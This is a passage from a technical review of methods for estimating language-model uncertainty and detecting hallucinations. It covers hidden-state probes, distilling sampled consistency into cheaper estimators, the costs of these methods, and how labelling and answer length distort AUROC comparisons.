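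The trivia figures are higher than an operator should expect because Obeso and colleagues kept only questions that the model got right in all five attempts or wrong in all five, which removes the borderline cases. Even so, with the 8B model, the entropy of the token probabilities, which requires no training, scored 0.938 and beat the linear probe.

A probe with a high AUROC can still make many mistakes in use. On long text, the best probes caught about 70% of invented entities when the threshold was set to wrongly flag 10% of real ones. In an answer with 30 real entities and 10 invented ones, such a probe would flag about seven of the invented ones and three of the real ones.

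Obeso and colleagues also let a probe stop the model mid-answer and replace the answer with a refusal. On short factual questions designed to be hard, this raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on the questions it attempted from 27.9% to 50.4%, but the model attempted 19.1% of questions, down from 76.1%. Per 100 questions, wrong answers fell from about 55 to 9 or 10, and right answers fell from about 21 to 10.

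Looking for entities also misses some kinds of error, such as a sentence that falsely connects a real senator to a real treaty. The labelling process sometimes marked the whole phrase in such cases, but the method was not designed for them.

### Checking the steps of an argument

Heads can also score the steps of a worked solution. Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (*ReProbe*, 2025) trained heads with under 10 million parameters on about 32,000 solutions to 10,800 maths problems, with a label for each step. They tested the heads on maths, planning and general-knowledge questions.

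With Qwen3-8B, the best head had an average area under the precision-recall curve of 0.604 for detecting wrong steps. Semantic entropy, computed from ten alternative versions of each step, scored 0.324, and random scoring got 0.278. The best of eight process reward models, which are separate language models trained to grade reasoning, had 7 billion parameters and scored 0.565.

The head's margin over semantic entropy is little evidence of how it would compare with sampling full solutions. There are often several correct next steps, so ten alternatives may differ even if none is wrong. Ni and colleagues did not test whether disagreement among the final answers of complete solutions would identify bad solutions as well as the head does.

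A linear probe on single tokens did much worse than the full head, with an average area 0.070 lower on maths and 0.157 lower on the planning and general-knowledge questions, which neither had trained on. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that small neural networks are better than linear probes at flagging invented entities. Still, Obeso and colleagues' results show that a linear probe can be good enough for some purposes.

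Ni and colleagues got their best results from hidden states, the opposite of what Shelmanov and colleagues found. On the unfamiliar tasks, hidden states scored 0.667, compared with 0.618 for attention weights with token scores. One possible reason is that Ni and colleagues had about ten times as many texts, which makes overfitting less likely. Another is that reasoning errors leave different traces from factual ones.

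For models that reason at length before answering, Ni and colleagues treated each sentence as a step. With Qwen3-32B, the head averaged 0.585, slightly below the best process reward model's 0.613, though it did better on the planning tasks. They didn't compare the head with sampling in this setting.

### What the labels cost

Labeling answers as correct or incorrect takes little compute when software can compare them with known answers, as in trivia or multiple-choice tests. For long answers, a model has to find and check each claim, and the compute required depends on how thoroughly it checks.

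Shelmanov and colleagues spent about $100 to label one model's answers to 3,300 biography prompts. Mistral 7B's answers contained 57,671 claims, so each label cost less than a fifth of a cent. GPT-4o judged the claims from its own knowledge. Obeso and colleagues used web searches, which brought the cost to about $0.70 per answer, or $5,600 for the 8,000 long answers they collected from each of their two main models. For three other models, they used only 2,000 answers each, at about $1,400 per model, and the probes with adapters still had AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.89 on long factual answers.

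At GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, ten extra answers to an ordinary chat query cost 12 cents. $100 of labels therefore costs as much as this sampling on about 830 queries, and $5,600 as much as on about 47,000. These prices are only a rough guide, because OpenAI's customers can't read the model's hidden states. A busy service would recover either sum quickly, but a hospital department with fifty queries a day would take two and a half years to recover the larger one.

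A model can also label its own solutions. When Qwen3-8B labelled the steps of its solutions, given the correct final answers, a head trained on those labels scored 0.604, slightly better than the 0.582 for a head trained on labels from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Self-labelling avoids the fee for outside labelling, which Ni and colleagues put at $200 in one place and more than $2,000 in another. However, it requires reference answers, which few real queries have.

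### When the model changes

A probe's weights apply only to the model it was trained on, because the same position in another model's hidden state may encode something else, or the hidden state may have a different length. After switching models, an operator has to record new signals and train again. Fine-tuned models may need their own heads too. Ghassabi, Baradaran Kashani and colleagues (2026), in *Gaokerena*, trained two Persian medical models from the same 8-billion-parameter base and built uncertainty heads for both.

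Training is fairly quick. Obeso and colleagues needed under two hours on one H100 for a probe with adapters on the 8B model. Ni and colleagues needed about 4 GPU-hours with hidden states but 32 with attention weights. Using attention weights rules out fast attention routines, as with RAUQ. Searching for good settings takes longer, and Shelmanov and colleagues report about 150 GPU-hours per model, including the search.

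The old labels may still be usable. An operator can run the labelled answers through the new model, record its hidden states and train a probe on those, even though the new model didn't write the answers. When Obeso and colleagues did this for Mistral Small 24B with answers from Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's AUROC was within 0.02 of that of a probe trained on Mistral's own answers. An update would then need only a few hours of computing and enough new labels to check the result. The method could work less well if the new model makes different kinds of errors.

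An operator can use the same approach to check a closed model by passing its finished answer to an open model with a probe. The extra compute is that of running the open model over the text. Among the five models Obeso and colleagues tested, applying a probe to another model's answers usually lowered AUROC by 0.02 to 0.04. Every probe did worse on text from larger models than on text from smaller ones, perhaps because small models don't encode some of the facts in a larger model's correct statements. The largest model in the study had 70 billion parameters, so a probe on a small open model may work poorly on a frontier model's answers.

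### Unfamiliar queries

The main risk with any trained estimator is that it performs worse on queries that differ from its training examples, and the size of the loss depends on how they differ. Obeso and colleagues found that on long text, probes trained only on trivia were about 0.10 in AUROC behind probes trained on long text, and adding more trivia questions did not close the gap. On trivia, probes trained on long text were less than 0.05 behind those trained on trivia. Trivia is cheaper to label, but training on it alone makes a probe less reliable for long answers.

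Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, found that training could lose its whole advantage. They compared trained probes with an untrained score that measures how widely each attention head spreads its attention:

s = 1 − Σⱼ aⱼ²

Here aⱼ is the attention weight on token j. The score is 0 if the head attends to a single token and approaches 1 as it spreads its attention over many. The method averages the score over all heads and the answer's tokens, and a higher average means more uncertainty. Ostmeier and colleagues tested it on five models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and five sets of questions, and its average AUROC was 0.736. A probe trained on hidden states from one kind of question and tested on another had an AUROC of 0.739, although its training sets had up to 30,000 labelled examples. The probe used only the final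 layer, so one on an earlier layer might have transferred better.

Some signals work only when the prompt has a particular form. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, the spread of attention in the model's first layer separated supported from unsupported answers with AUROCs of 0.866 to 0.941 when the prompt included an evidence passage. The result didn't carry over to questions without a passage, presumably because the signal reflects whether the answer matches the passage.

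In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 detection methods through the same procedure on 17 datasets, including summaries, code and tool use. They found that access to a model's internals raises the best achievable performance but does not reliably help, and that the ranking of methods depends on the task and the model. An operator who trains a probe should therefore hold out some labelled queries from the actual service and use them to compare the probe with an untrained score such as token entropy, which needs no labels to run and sometimes does just as well.

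## Training a model to predict what sampling would show

Correctness labels are often the hardest part of a probe's training data to get. Consistency distillation replaces them with a score that can be computed without outside knowledge. An operator samples many answers to each of several thousand training queries, computes the score from those answers, and trains an estimator to predict it in one pass. Repeated sampling is then needed only for the training queries, not for new ones.

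Researchers call the sampled score the teacher and the trained estimator the student. The student may be a linear probe, a larger network or the language model itself with adjusted weights. Nobody has to know the right answers, so the training queries can come straight from the operator's own service. (MetaUE works in much the same way, but its target comes from one partial answer.)

### Distilling an ensemble

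The idea comes from work on ensembles, which are sets of neural networks trained separately for the same task. Disagreement among the members indicates uncertainty, but every prediction requires running all of them. Ordinary distillation trains one network to reproduce the ensemble's average prediction, which saves compute but loses information about the disagreement. Suppose two networks are classifying a picture as a cat or a dog. The average is 50% for each animal whether both networks are undecided or one is certain it's a cat and the other is certain it's a dog. Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019) trained a single network to output a distribution over the members' predictions in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, which distinguishes the two cases.

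With a language model, repeated samples from one model take the place of the ensemble. *Self-Distribution Distillation* (2022) points out that distilling an ensemble's diversity is useful only if its members' predictions are diverse. Likewise, if an instruction-tuned model gives nearly the same answer every time, right or wrong, almost all the training targets are zero and the student has nothing to learn from them.

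### Semantic entropy probes

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, used the simplest kind of student, a linear probe. For each training question, they generated one greedy answer and stored a hidden state. They then drew ten more answers at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning and computed the discrete semantic entropy H. Next they divided the questions into a low-entropy and a high-entropy class, choosing the threshold that minimises

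Σ_low (H − H̄_low)² + Σ_high (H − H̄_high)²

where H̄_low and H̄_high are the average entropies of the two classes. This makes each class as uniform as possible. For the five entropies in the earlier AUROC example (0, 0.33, 0.61, 0.69 and 1.28), the best threshold leaves 1.28 alone in the high class. Finally, they fitted a logistic regression that predicts the class from the hidden state. The two classes lose detail, since 0 and 0.69 now count as the same, but the regression outputs a probability, so it can still rank queries finely.

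The probes predicted the entropy found by sampling fairly well. When they read the last token of the answer, their AUROC for separating high from low entropy was between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and the questions. It was only slightly lower when they read the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. These figures measure how well the probes agree with sampling, not how well they detect errors. Some of the highest figures come from one of the four question sets, on biomedicine, where a probe can score well by recognising the type of question. Many questions in that set are yes-or-no, so they allow few different answers and tend to have low entropy.

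Another experiment suggests that the probes do more than that. Kossen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B trivia questions with and without a passage containing the answer. The passage raised the model's accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered its average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates also fell, although its training data had no such passages.

Kossen and colleagues also compared these entropy probes with correctness probes at detecting wrong answers. When the test and training questions came from the same set, the two did about equally well, with the entropy probe's AUROC ranging from 2.0 points lower to 2.8 points higher across six combinations of model and answer length. On question sets that neither probe had trained on, the entropy probe did better in all six, by 2.2 to 10.5 points. It still did worse than semantic entropy computed from ten fresh samples.

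They attribute the better transfer to uncertainty being a property of the model, whereas correctness also depends on the outside world. In support of this, hidden states predicted the entropy class more accurately than they predicted correctness. The correctness probes may also have overfitted to the topics in their training data. The models in these tests date from 2023 and 2024, so the size of the advantage may have changed.

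OpenHalDet, a later benchmark by Li and colleagues, uses the name "semantic entropy probes" for a detector trained on labels that mark answers as correct or hallucinated. This detector is therefore a correctness probe, and its results are not evidence about distilling entropy.

### Predicting a distribution of meanings

A semantic entropy probe reduces ten answers to one number. Phillips and colleagues propose Semantic Self-Distillation, which trains the student to predict how the answers are distributed. For each of 4,000 training questions, they drew 32 answers and turned each into a vector using an embedding model, which places texts with similar meanings close together. They then reduced the vectors to the 16 dimensions in which the answers varied most.

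The student is a network with 0.6 to 10 million parameters that reads the hidden state h of the prompt's last token. It outputs a probability density over answer vectors z, built from up to ten bell-shaped components:

q(z | h) = Σₖ πₖ(h) · N(z; μₖ(h), σₖ²(h))

Each component has a weight πₖ, a centre μₖ and a width σₖ in every dimension. If a model would answer "Canberra" nine times in ten and "Sydney" otherwise, a well-trained student model puts a component with a large weight near the vector for Canberra and one with a small weight near the vector for Sydney. Training raises the density where the sampled answers fell.

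The uncertainty score is a variant of entropy that the software can calculate exactly from the components:

H₂ = −ln ∫ q(z | h)² dz

For separate groups of answers, the integral corresponds to the probability that two random answers have the same meaning. That probability is 0.82 for a 9-1 split and 0.30 for a 4-3-2-1 split, so the scores would be 0.20 and 1.20.

Besides comparing semantic entropy with a correctness probe, as described earlier, Phillips and colleagues tested three other methods on the same seven models. In the table, teacher dispersion is the spread of the 32 answer vectors, the sampling-based counterpart of the distilled density's score. The last two columns give the average AUROC for detecting wrong answers.

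| Method | Training target | Extra answers per query | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | None | 32 | 0.804 | 0.663 |
| Correctness probe | Right or wrong | 0 | 0.771 | 0.679 |
| Semantic entropy probe | High or low entropy | 0 | 0.759 | 0.628 |
| Distilled density | 32 answer vectors | 0 | 0.708 | 0.623 |
| Teacher dispersion | None | 32 | 0.699 | 0.647 |

Replacing 32 samples with an entropy probe lowered the AUROC by an average of 0.045 on trivia and 0.035 on the exam questions. The loss on trivia ranged from 0.003 with Qwen3 4B to 0.107 with Llama 3.1 8B, so the average is a poor estimate of the loss for any one model. The correctness probe beat the entropy probe on both sets of questions, but each probe was trained and tested on the same kind of question, and Kossen and colleagues had found little difference between the two probes under that condition.

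The distilled density did slightly better than its teacher on trivia, but semantic entropy computed from the same 32 answers had an AUROC 0.105 higher than teacher dispersion. Reducing the vectors to 16 dimensions also lowered the teacher's score. With 128 dimensions, teacher dispersion reached 0.757 and the student only 0.703. Phillips and colleagues chose 16 because the student did best there, which is reasonable for building a student but not for showing that it matches sampling.

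Making the student larger barely helped, which suggests that the information in the hidden state limits its performance. Adding the last three layers' hidden states raised the AUROC by 0.014 and 0.018 for two models and lowered it by 0.032 for a third. Students that agreed more closely with their teachers tended to have a higher AUROC, with a rank correlation of 0.65 across models and settings. In the worst cases, the agreement was near zero. Phillips and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the agreement on held-out queries before using a student. This requires no labels, only sampled answers to a few hundred queries.

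A student trained on one set of questions and tested on the other had an AUROC 0.04 to 0.05 lower than one trained on the same kind of question as the test set. Students trained on trivia and tested on exam questions had an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.60, not far above chance.

The predicted density can also score a particular answer by how likely its vector is. The score distinguished the model's answer from an answer to some other question with AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.99, but it distinguished right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of only 0.52 to 0.62. It is therefore useful for catching an answer attached to the wrong question, for instance by a faulty cache, but unreliable for catching plausible mistakes.

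### Distilling first, then adding labels

Sampled scores and correctness labels can also be used one after the other, as in EliCal, a method from *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025; not the group behind ReProbe). Its student consists of low-rank adapters in every layer of the language model and a linear output applied to the last token of the question.

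In the first stage, the student learns to predict self-consistency, measured as the share of 20 sampled answers that agree in meaning with the greedy answer. The training set had 567,647 factual questions from five datasets. In the second stage, the student continues training on as few as 1,000 questions with known answers, this time to predict the share of the 20 sampled answers that are correct.

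The table gives AUROC as a percentage for Qwen2.5-7B. The familiar questions come from the five training datasets and the unfamiliar ones from five others.

| Score | Extra answers per query | Familiar questions | Unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency, 2 samples | 2 | 68.0 | 65.6 |
| Self-consistency, 20 samples | 20 | 73.6 | 70.2 |
| Distilled from 2 samples | 0 | 70.7 | 69.9 |
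| Distilled from 20 samples | 0 | 71.2 | 69.7 |
| 1,000 labelled questions only | 0 | 73.4 | 77.3 |
| Distilled, then 1,000 labelled questions | 0 | 84.4 | 84.5 |
| All 567,647 questions labelled | 0 | 86.2 | 85.8 |

Distillation alone scored 2.4 points lower than 20 samples on familiar questions and 0.5 points lower on unfamiliar ones. With a 32-billion-parameter model, it scored 2.3 points lower on familiar questions and 0.8 points higher on unfamiliar ones. Adding the 1,000 labelled questions made a much larger difference than the choice between sampling and distillation. Training a distilled student on those labels gave a score 11 points higher on familiar questions than using the labels alone.

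The benefit of labels varied by dataset, which the averages don't show. On TriviaQA, 20 samples reached 90.2, and the student with 1,000 labelled questions reached 87.5. Labelling every training question raised the student only to 89.0. But on 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require combining several facts, 20 samples reached 55.4, barely above chance, and the labels raised the student from 54.4 to 82.1. The model probably repeats many of its mistakes from sample to sample on those questions. An operator whose queries resemble trivia would lose little by distilling without labels, but the resulting score would be nearly useless for queries like those in 2WikiMultihopQA.

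EliCal saves less compute than a probe. Its adapters change the model's hidden states, so the server has to process the prompt twice if the answer is to come from the unmodified model. With output tokens priced at five times input tokens, this adds 40% to the cost of the ordinary chat query and 97% to the cost of the long-document query. Ten extra answers to the long-document query would add only 29% if they shared a single pass over the prompt. A linear output without adapters avoids the second pass, but Ni, Bi and colleagues found that it performed worse.

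### Why a student can beat its teacher

In EliCal, a student trained on two samples per question beat the two-sample score it was trained to predict, by 2.7 points on familiar questions and 4.3 on unfamiliar ones. This is possible because much of the error in a small sample is random, and the student can't predict random error from the question.

Let s be a question's true self-consistency and ŝ the estimate from a few samples, which is right on average. The student f reads a hidden state h. Training minimises the squared error, which has two parts:

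E[(f(h) − ŝ)²] = E[(f(h) − E[s | h])²] + E[(ŝ − E[s | h])²]

The second part doesn't depend on the student, so training can reduce only the first. The first part is zero when the student predicts the average true self-consistency of questions with that hidden state. With noisier targets, the student needs more training questions, but its ideal prediction stays the same.

Suppose 1,000 training questions have similar hidden states and a true self-consistency of 0.7. With two samples each, about 490 get a score of 1, 420 get 0.5 and 90 get 0. These scores have a standard deviation of 0.32, but their average is within about 0.01 of 0.7. A student that can't distinguish the questions will predict about 0.7 for all of them, whereas two fresh samples on a new question of this kind will give 0, 0.5 or 1.

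The student gives the same score to two questions with similar hidden states, even when the model is confident in one answer and uncertain about the other. Sampling can tell them apart. Drawing more samples reduces the random error in the teacher's scores but doesn't give the student the information it lacks. On familiar questions, the teacher improved from 68.0 with two samples to 71.4 with five, 72.8 with ten and 73.6 with 20, while the students trained on those scores stayed between 70.7 and 71.5. The distilled score therefore performed about as well as sampling five times.

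*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) compares only two answers per training question and records a 1 if they agree and a 0 if they don't. A question with a self-consistency of 0.7 gives a 1 in 70% of cases, so the record is correct on average, but a single record reveals very little about its question. Pooling the records from many questions is enough to train an estimator that needs only one answer. Using so few answers matters most for reasoning models, because generating a hundred long solutions per training question would take a lot of compute.

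Semantic entropy estimated from a few samples is too low on average, and a student trained on these estimates will also learn values that are too low, because averaging removes random error but not bias. This does no harm if the queries' ranking by entropy stays the same.

Smoothing also helps with ties. If a model gives a different answer 5% of the time, ten samples will all agree in 60% of cases. The teacher's score is then zero, as it would be for a question the model always answers the same way. The student may have learned from similar questions that some disagreement is likely, and can give the question a higher score. Phillips and colleagues suggest this as one reason their student beat its teacher on trivia. Smoothing can also flag some errors that the model repeats every time, but only if the model is inconsistent on similar questions.

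### Teaching the model to state the score

Distillation can also improve a model's stated confidence, which an application can use without access to the model's internals. In *Uncertainty Distillation*, Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025) trained models to state their confidence, using 20,000 questions and 100 sampled answers to each.

One method first computes the share of samples that gave each answer, then uses the known correct answers to convert shares into probabilities. If answers given in 70 of 100 samples are right 55% of the time, an answer with that share gets a confidence of 55%. The method then divides the confidence scale into five equal bands, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence", and fine-tunes the model on its own answers with the matching phrase attached.

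The table compares the fine-tuned models with semantic entropy from 20 samples. SocialIQA is a set of questions about everyday social situations.

| Model and questions | AUROC, fine-tuned | AUROC, 20 samples | Answer accuracy, fine-tuned | Answer accuracy, 20-sample method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B, MMLU | 0.693 | 0.667 | 60.1% | 57.7% |
| Llama-3B, MMLU | 0.743 | 0.646 | 53.2% | 56.0% |
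| Ministral-8B, SocialIQA | 0.632 | 0.603 | 71.2% | 65.9% |
| Llama-3B, SocialIQA | 0.784 | 0.601 | 65.3% | 67.5% |

One answer with a stated confidence beat 20 samples in all four cases, but the comparison favours the fine-tuned models. Hager and colleagues also grouped the sampled scores into five bands, which creates ties that a real system could avoid. The fine-tuned models also used 20,000 labelled questions, which the sampled scores did not. For Llama-3B on SocialIQA, leaving out the step that uses the labels lowered the fine-tuned model's AUROC from 0.784 to 0.680, which removed more than half of its lead over sampling.

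Fine-tuning also changed the answers. Compared with the answers in the 20-sample test, accuracy rose for Ministral and fell for Llama. The original models did better still when Hager and colleagues simply asked for an answer and a confidence, and compared with those results, fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 8.1 percentage points. This is partly because the model needs to train on wrong answers marked as doubtful, which can make it more likely to give wrong answers. In a test with a much smaller model, raising the number of wrong examples per question from zero to three increased the AUROC from 0.723 to 0.757 but cut accuracy from 52.9% to 44.7%.

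Leaving wrong answers out of the training data can make a model's stated confidence less informative. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, preregistered a plan to train Gemma 3 4B on trivia questions with ten sampled answers each, keeping only questions whose most common answer was right. Nearly all of the 1,107 remaining examples had a target confidence of 95%, so the model learned to write 95% whatever the question. The AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. Under the plan's rules, the experiment had to stop.

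Cacioli then removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions, which raised the AUROC to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence targets stayed at 0.501, so the improvement came from the targets rather than from fine-tuning itself. But this run was not part of the registered plan, and it used one small model trained once. The model nearly always wrote either 5% or 95%, and it was right 22% of the time when it wrote 5% and 77% of the time when it wrote 95%. Accuracy on trivia was again about 7.5 points lower than before training. A linear probe on the original model's hidden states had an AUROC of 0.805 in its main configuration and does not change the model's answers, so an operator with access to the internals would have little reason to prefer the fine-tuned model.

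Cacioli reports that ten-sample self-consistency had an AUROC of 0.999 and that distillation therefore lost about 22.5% of the signal. Both figures are misleading, because "self-consistency" here means the number of sampled answers that were correct. Counting them requires the true answer, since a model can't work out for itself which of its samples are correct, as *Position* (2026) notes in a discussion of calibration. If a model answers "Sydney" ten times when asked for the capital of Australia, its self-consistency in the usual sense is 1, but Cacioli's count is 0. An operator who could compute that count for a live query would already know the answer, so the 0.999 is not a baseline that anyone could deploy, and the 22.5% doesn't measure how much is lost by replacing real sampling. A fair estimate would need the AUROC of agreement among the ten answers, which Cacioli doesn't report.

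One way to protect accuracy is to train the confidence separately from the answer. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, gave Qwen2.5-7B a question with an answer it had already written, and trained it by reinforcement learning to reason about its uncertainty and then state a number u. The reward was

R = 1 − max(0.05, |u − u*|)

where u* is an entropy score from sampled answers, converted into a probability of error with the help of correctness labels. Any number within 0.05 of the target earned the full reward. The trained adapters are active only while the model states its uncertainty, so the answers don't change.

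On trivia and search questions, the trained model's AUROC was 0.815, compared with 0.662 for the untrained model when it reasoned first. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy, fell from 34% to 7%. On maths problems absent from the training data, the trained model's AUROC was only 0.667, though its calibration error was 3%. A version trained directly on correctness ranked answers slightly better on both sets of questions, but its calibration error on the maths problems was 33%. Jenane and colleagues did not test sampling itself, so it is unknown how much performance the model loses relative to the sampling it was trained to predict.

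The reasoning also takes compute. If it is 150 tokens long and the server has to process both the prompt and the answer again with the adapters on, scoring the ordinary chat answer adds 82% to the compute used to produce it. Sampling one extra answer would add 60%.

Other measures of confidence can also serve as the training target. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) trains a predictor that reads only the question to reproduce confidence measured after the answer, which takes 2.3 to 2.5 times as much compute to obtain. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the scores of a correctness probe to train reasoning models. They sampled 20 solutions per question, replaced the confidence stated in each with the probe's score, and fine-tuned a model on the edited text. In one example, the model had named York instead of Glasgow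 as the first British European City of Culture with a confidence of 85, and the probe lowered this to 66. On unfamiliar factual questions, fine-tuning reduced the calibration error of Qwen3-14B from 54% to 11%.

Xi and colleagues' comparison of teachers shows a limit to the averaging argument. The share of the 20 answers that were correct estimated the model's accuracy better than the probe did, but the student trained on it was less well calibrated. They attribute this to variation in the share that the hidden state doesn't encode. A large model can memorise this variation for each training question instead of averaging over it, which doesn't help on new questions. The probe's scores depend only on the hidden state, so they contain less of this variation. Averaging the probe's score over all 20 answers to a question reduced the calibration error a little further, to 10%.

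### When the one-off sampling pays for itself

Hager and colleagues generated 100 answers to each of 20,000 questions, or 2 million answers in total. If every live query would otherwise have needed 20 samples, the trained model saves that many generations after 100,000 queries. The same calculation gives very different results for the other studies, as the table shows. The calculation assumes that every generated answer takes the same amount of compute, and it leaves out labels, comparisons of meaning and the training itself.

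| Method | Questions × answers | Training answers | Break-even if each query needed 20 samples | Break-even if each query needed 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, Gemma 3 4B | 2,000 × 10 | 20,000 | 1,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
| Semantic Self-Distillation | 4,000 × 32 | 128,000 | 6,400 | 128,000 |
| EliCal, two-sample version | 567,647 × 2 | 1.1 million | 57,000 | 1.1 million |
| Uncertainty Distillation | 20,000 × 100 | 2 million | 100,000 | 2 million |
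| EliCal, 20-sample version | 567,647 × 20 | 11.4 million | 568,000 | 11.4 million |

The last column matters because few operators need 20 samples. For a reasoning model, sampling one extra answer gives most of the benefit of repeated sampling when the score combines agreement and stated confidence. Compared with sampling one extra answer per query, Uncertainty Distillation takes 2 million queries to save as much compute as its training used.

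Training answers can cost less than live ones because nobody is waiting for them. At the half-price batch rates that some providers offer, the 100,000 queries would cost as much as 50,000 at full price. If the operator has enough questions, sampling two answers to each of many questions also uses the budget better than sampling a hundred answers to each of a few. The two EliCal versions had nearly the same AUROC, although one needed ten times as many answers.

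The cost depends on the length of the answers. At GPT-6.2 Astra's output price, 2 million answers of 300 tokens cost $24,000, and 2 million reasoning outputs of 5,000 tokens cost $400,000. A service with a million queries a day would reach 100,000 queries in under two and a half hours. The hospital department with fifty queries a day would need five and a half years, and would almost certainly have changed models by then.

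Like a correctness probe, the predictor has to be retrained when the model changes. Here the operator also has to draw new samples, because the sampled scores describe only the model that produced them. A developer may be able to avoid much of this sampling. Phillips and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning already generates several answers to each training prompt, and a developer could reuse them as the teacher's samples. These answers would have to come from near the end of training, since answers from an earlier version may not reflect the finished model's uncertainty.

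## How far the reported losses can be trusted

In published tests, replacing full sampling with an estimator that needs less compute usually lowers the AUROC by a few hundredths. In Phillips and colleagues' comparison on trivia, for example, semantic entropy from 32 samples had an AUROC of 0.804, compared with 0.759 for an entropy probe. That gap means more missed errors than its size suggests. However, the way researchers label answers, word prompts or set up the sampling could create or hide a gap this small.

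### From AUROC to missed errors

AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, but an operator uses only one. To estimate how many errors a threshold catches, assume that the uncertainty scores of correct answers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that those of wrong answers follow one with mean d and the same standard deviation. The difference between a random wrong answer's score and a random correct answer's score then has mean d and standard deviation √2, so

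AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Solving for d gives 1.21 for an AUROC of 0.804 and 0.99 for 0.759.

Suppose the operator is willing to flag 10% of correct answers. The threshold is then 1.28, because 10% of a standard normal distribution lies above that point. The share of wrong answers above it is

1 − Φ(1.28 − d)

which is 47% for semantic entropy and 39% for the probe. If 300 of 1,000 answers are wrong, sampling catches about 142 errors and the probe about 116, and each also flags 70 correct answers. The probe therefore misses about 16% more errors than sampling does.

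This is only an illustration, because real scores are seldom normally distributed. Discrete semantic entropy, for instance, is exactly zero for many answers. The formula does fit one measured case well, predicting that a score with an AUROC of 0.90 catches 70% of errors, which is about what Obeso and colleagues found for their best probes. But a score with an AUROC of 0.804 catches 62% of errors if the scores of wrong answers are twice as spread out as those of correct ones, and only 26% if they are half as spread out. An operator should therefore count the errors caught at the intended threshold.

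### Who decides which answers are wrong

To compute an AUROC, researchers need labels for right and wrong answers, which they usually get from software that compares each answer with a reference. ROUGE-L, a common choice, finds the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in the same order. Its score, from 0 to 1, combines the share of the answer and the share of the reference that this sequence covers. Researchers often count an answer as correct if it scores above 0.3 or 0.5. At either cutoff, the correct answer "The capital of Australia is Canberra" fails against the reference "Canberra" with a score of 0.29, while the wrong answer "1 October 1989" passes against the reference "1 October 1998" with a score of 0.67.

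*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared labels based on ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, with labels from GPT-4o-mini, which was given the reference and judged whether each answer was right. For Mistral 7B's answers to real Google queries, switching from ROUGE-L to the judge's labels lowered the AUROC of perplexity (which ranks answers in the same order as average log-probability per token) from 0.852 to 0.584, and that of semantic entropy from 0.836 to 0.729. Perplexity, which uses one answer, therefore seems slightly better than semantic entropy with ten samples under ROUGE-L, but it is far worse under the judge's labels. The paper gives perplexity's drop as 45.9%, but that divides by the lower value, and the drop relative to 0.852 is 31%. The effect depends on the model, since for Llama 3.1 8B neither score's average over three question sets changed by more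 than about 0.01.

Judges make mistakes too. Three people checked 200 of Mistral's answers, a sample with many disagreements between ROUGE-L and the judge. They agreed with 74% of the judge's "wrong" labels and 40% of ROUGE-L's. Both figures would probably be higher in a random sample. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, checked 300 labels from another judge, Llama 3.1 70B, and disagreed with only one.

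Random labelling errors pull every method's AUROC towards 0.5 without favouring any method. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give a formula for this. If each label has a probability p of being wrong, whatever the answer, an AUROC of A becomes

A′ = (1 − 2p)A + p

With a label error rate of p = 0.1, the AUROCs of 0.804 and 0.759 become 0.743 and 0.707, and the gap shrinks from 0.045 to 0.036. These figures assume that half the answers are wrong; if only a fifth are wrong, the gap shrinks to 0.030. Noisy labels therefore make a lower-compute estimator look closer to sampling than it is.

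Labelling errors that depend on the answer can also change which method ranks highest. Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how often each of 14 methods was among the best three on question answering, first with results averaged over several judges and then with the labelling rule that suited each method best. With the averaged results, which rely on more careful labels, sampling led. A length-adjusted version of semantic entropy, which uses sampling, was in the top three in 56% of tests, compared with 38% for the whole-answer log-probability and 13% for perplexity. With the most favourable rule for each method, the figures were 67%, 69% and 44%. Three of the four researchers had earlier proposed the whole-answer score as a replacement for sampling, so they had no obvious reason to favour sampling here.

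They also found that an AUROC computed with labels from a single judge can have a standard deviation of up to 0.04, nearly as large as the gap of 0.045. Using four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten brought little further benefit. Comparing two methods on the same labels cancels some of this error, but comparing figures from two papers that used different judges does not.

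### Answer length

Length can bias both the correctness labels and the uncertainty scores. A correct answer's ROUGE-L score falls as the answer gets longer, and so does the probability of the whole answer. The labels and uncertainty scores then agree for a reason unrelated to whether the answer is correct. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) tested eight uncertainty methods with seven ways of labelling answers. Counting an answer's tokens or characters was competitive with the uncertainty methods under word-overlap labels, but came last when models judged the answers. Of the labelling methods, model judges also agreed best with human labels on 450 answers.

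*The Illusion of Progress* isolated the effect by repeating sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds no information. With ROUGE-L labels, the AUROC on the Google queries rose from 0.852 to 0.964 after four repetitions.

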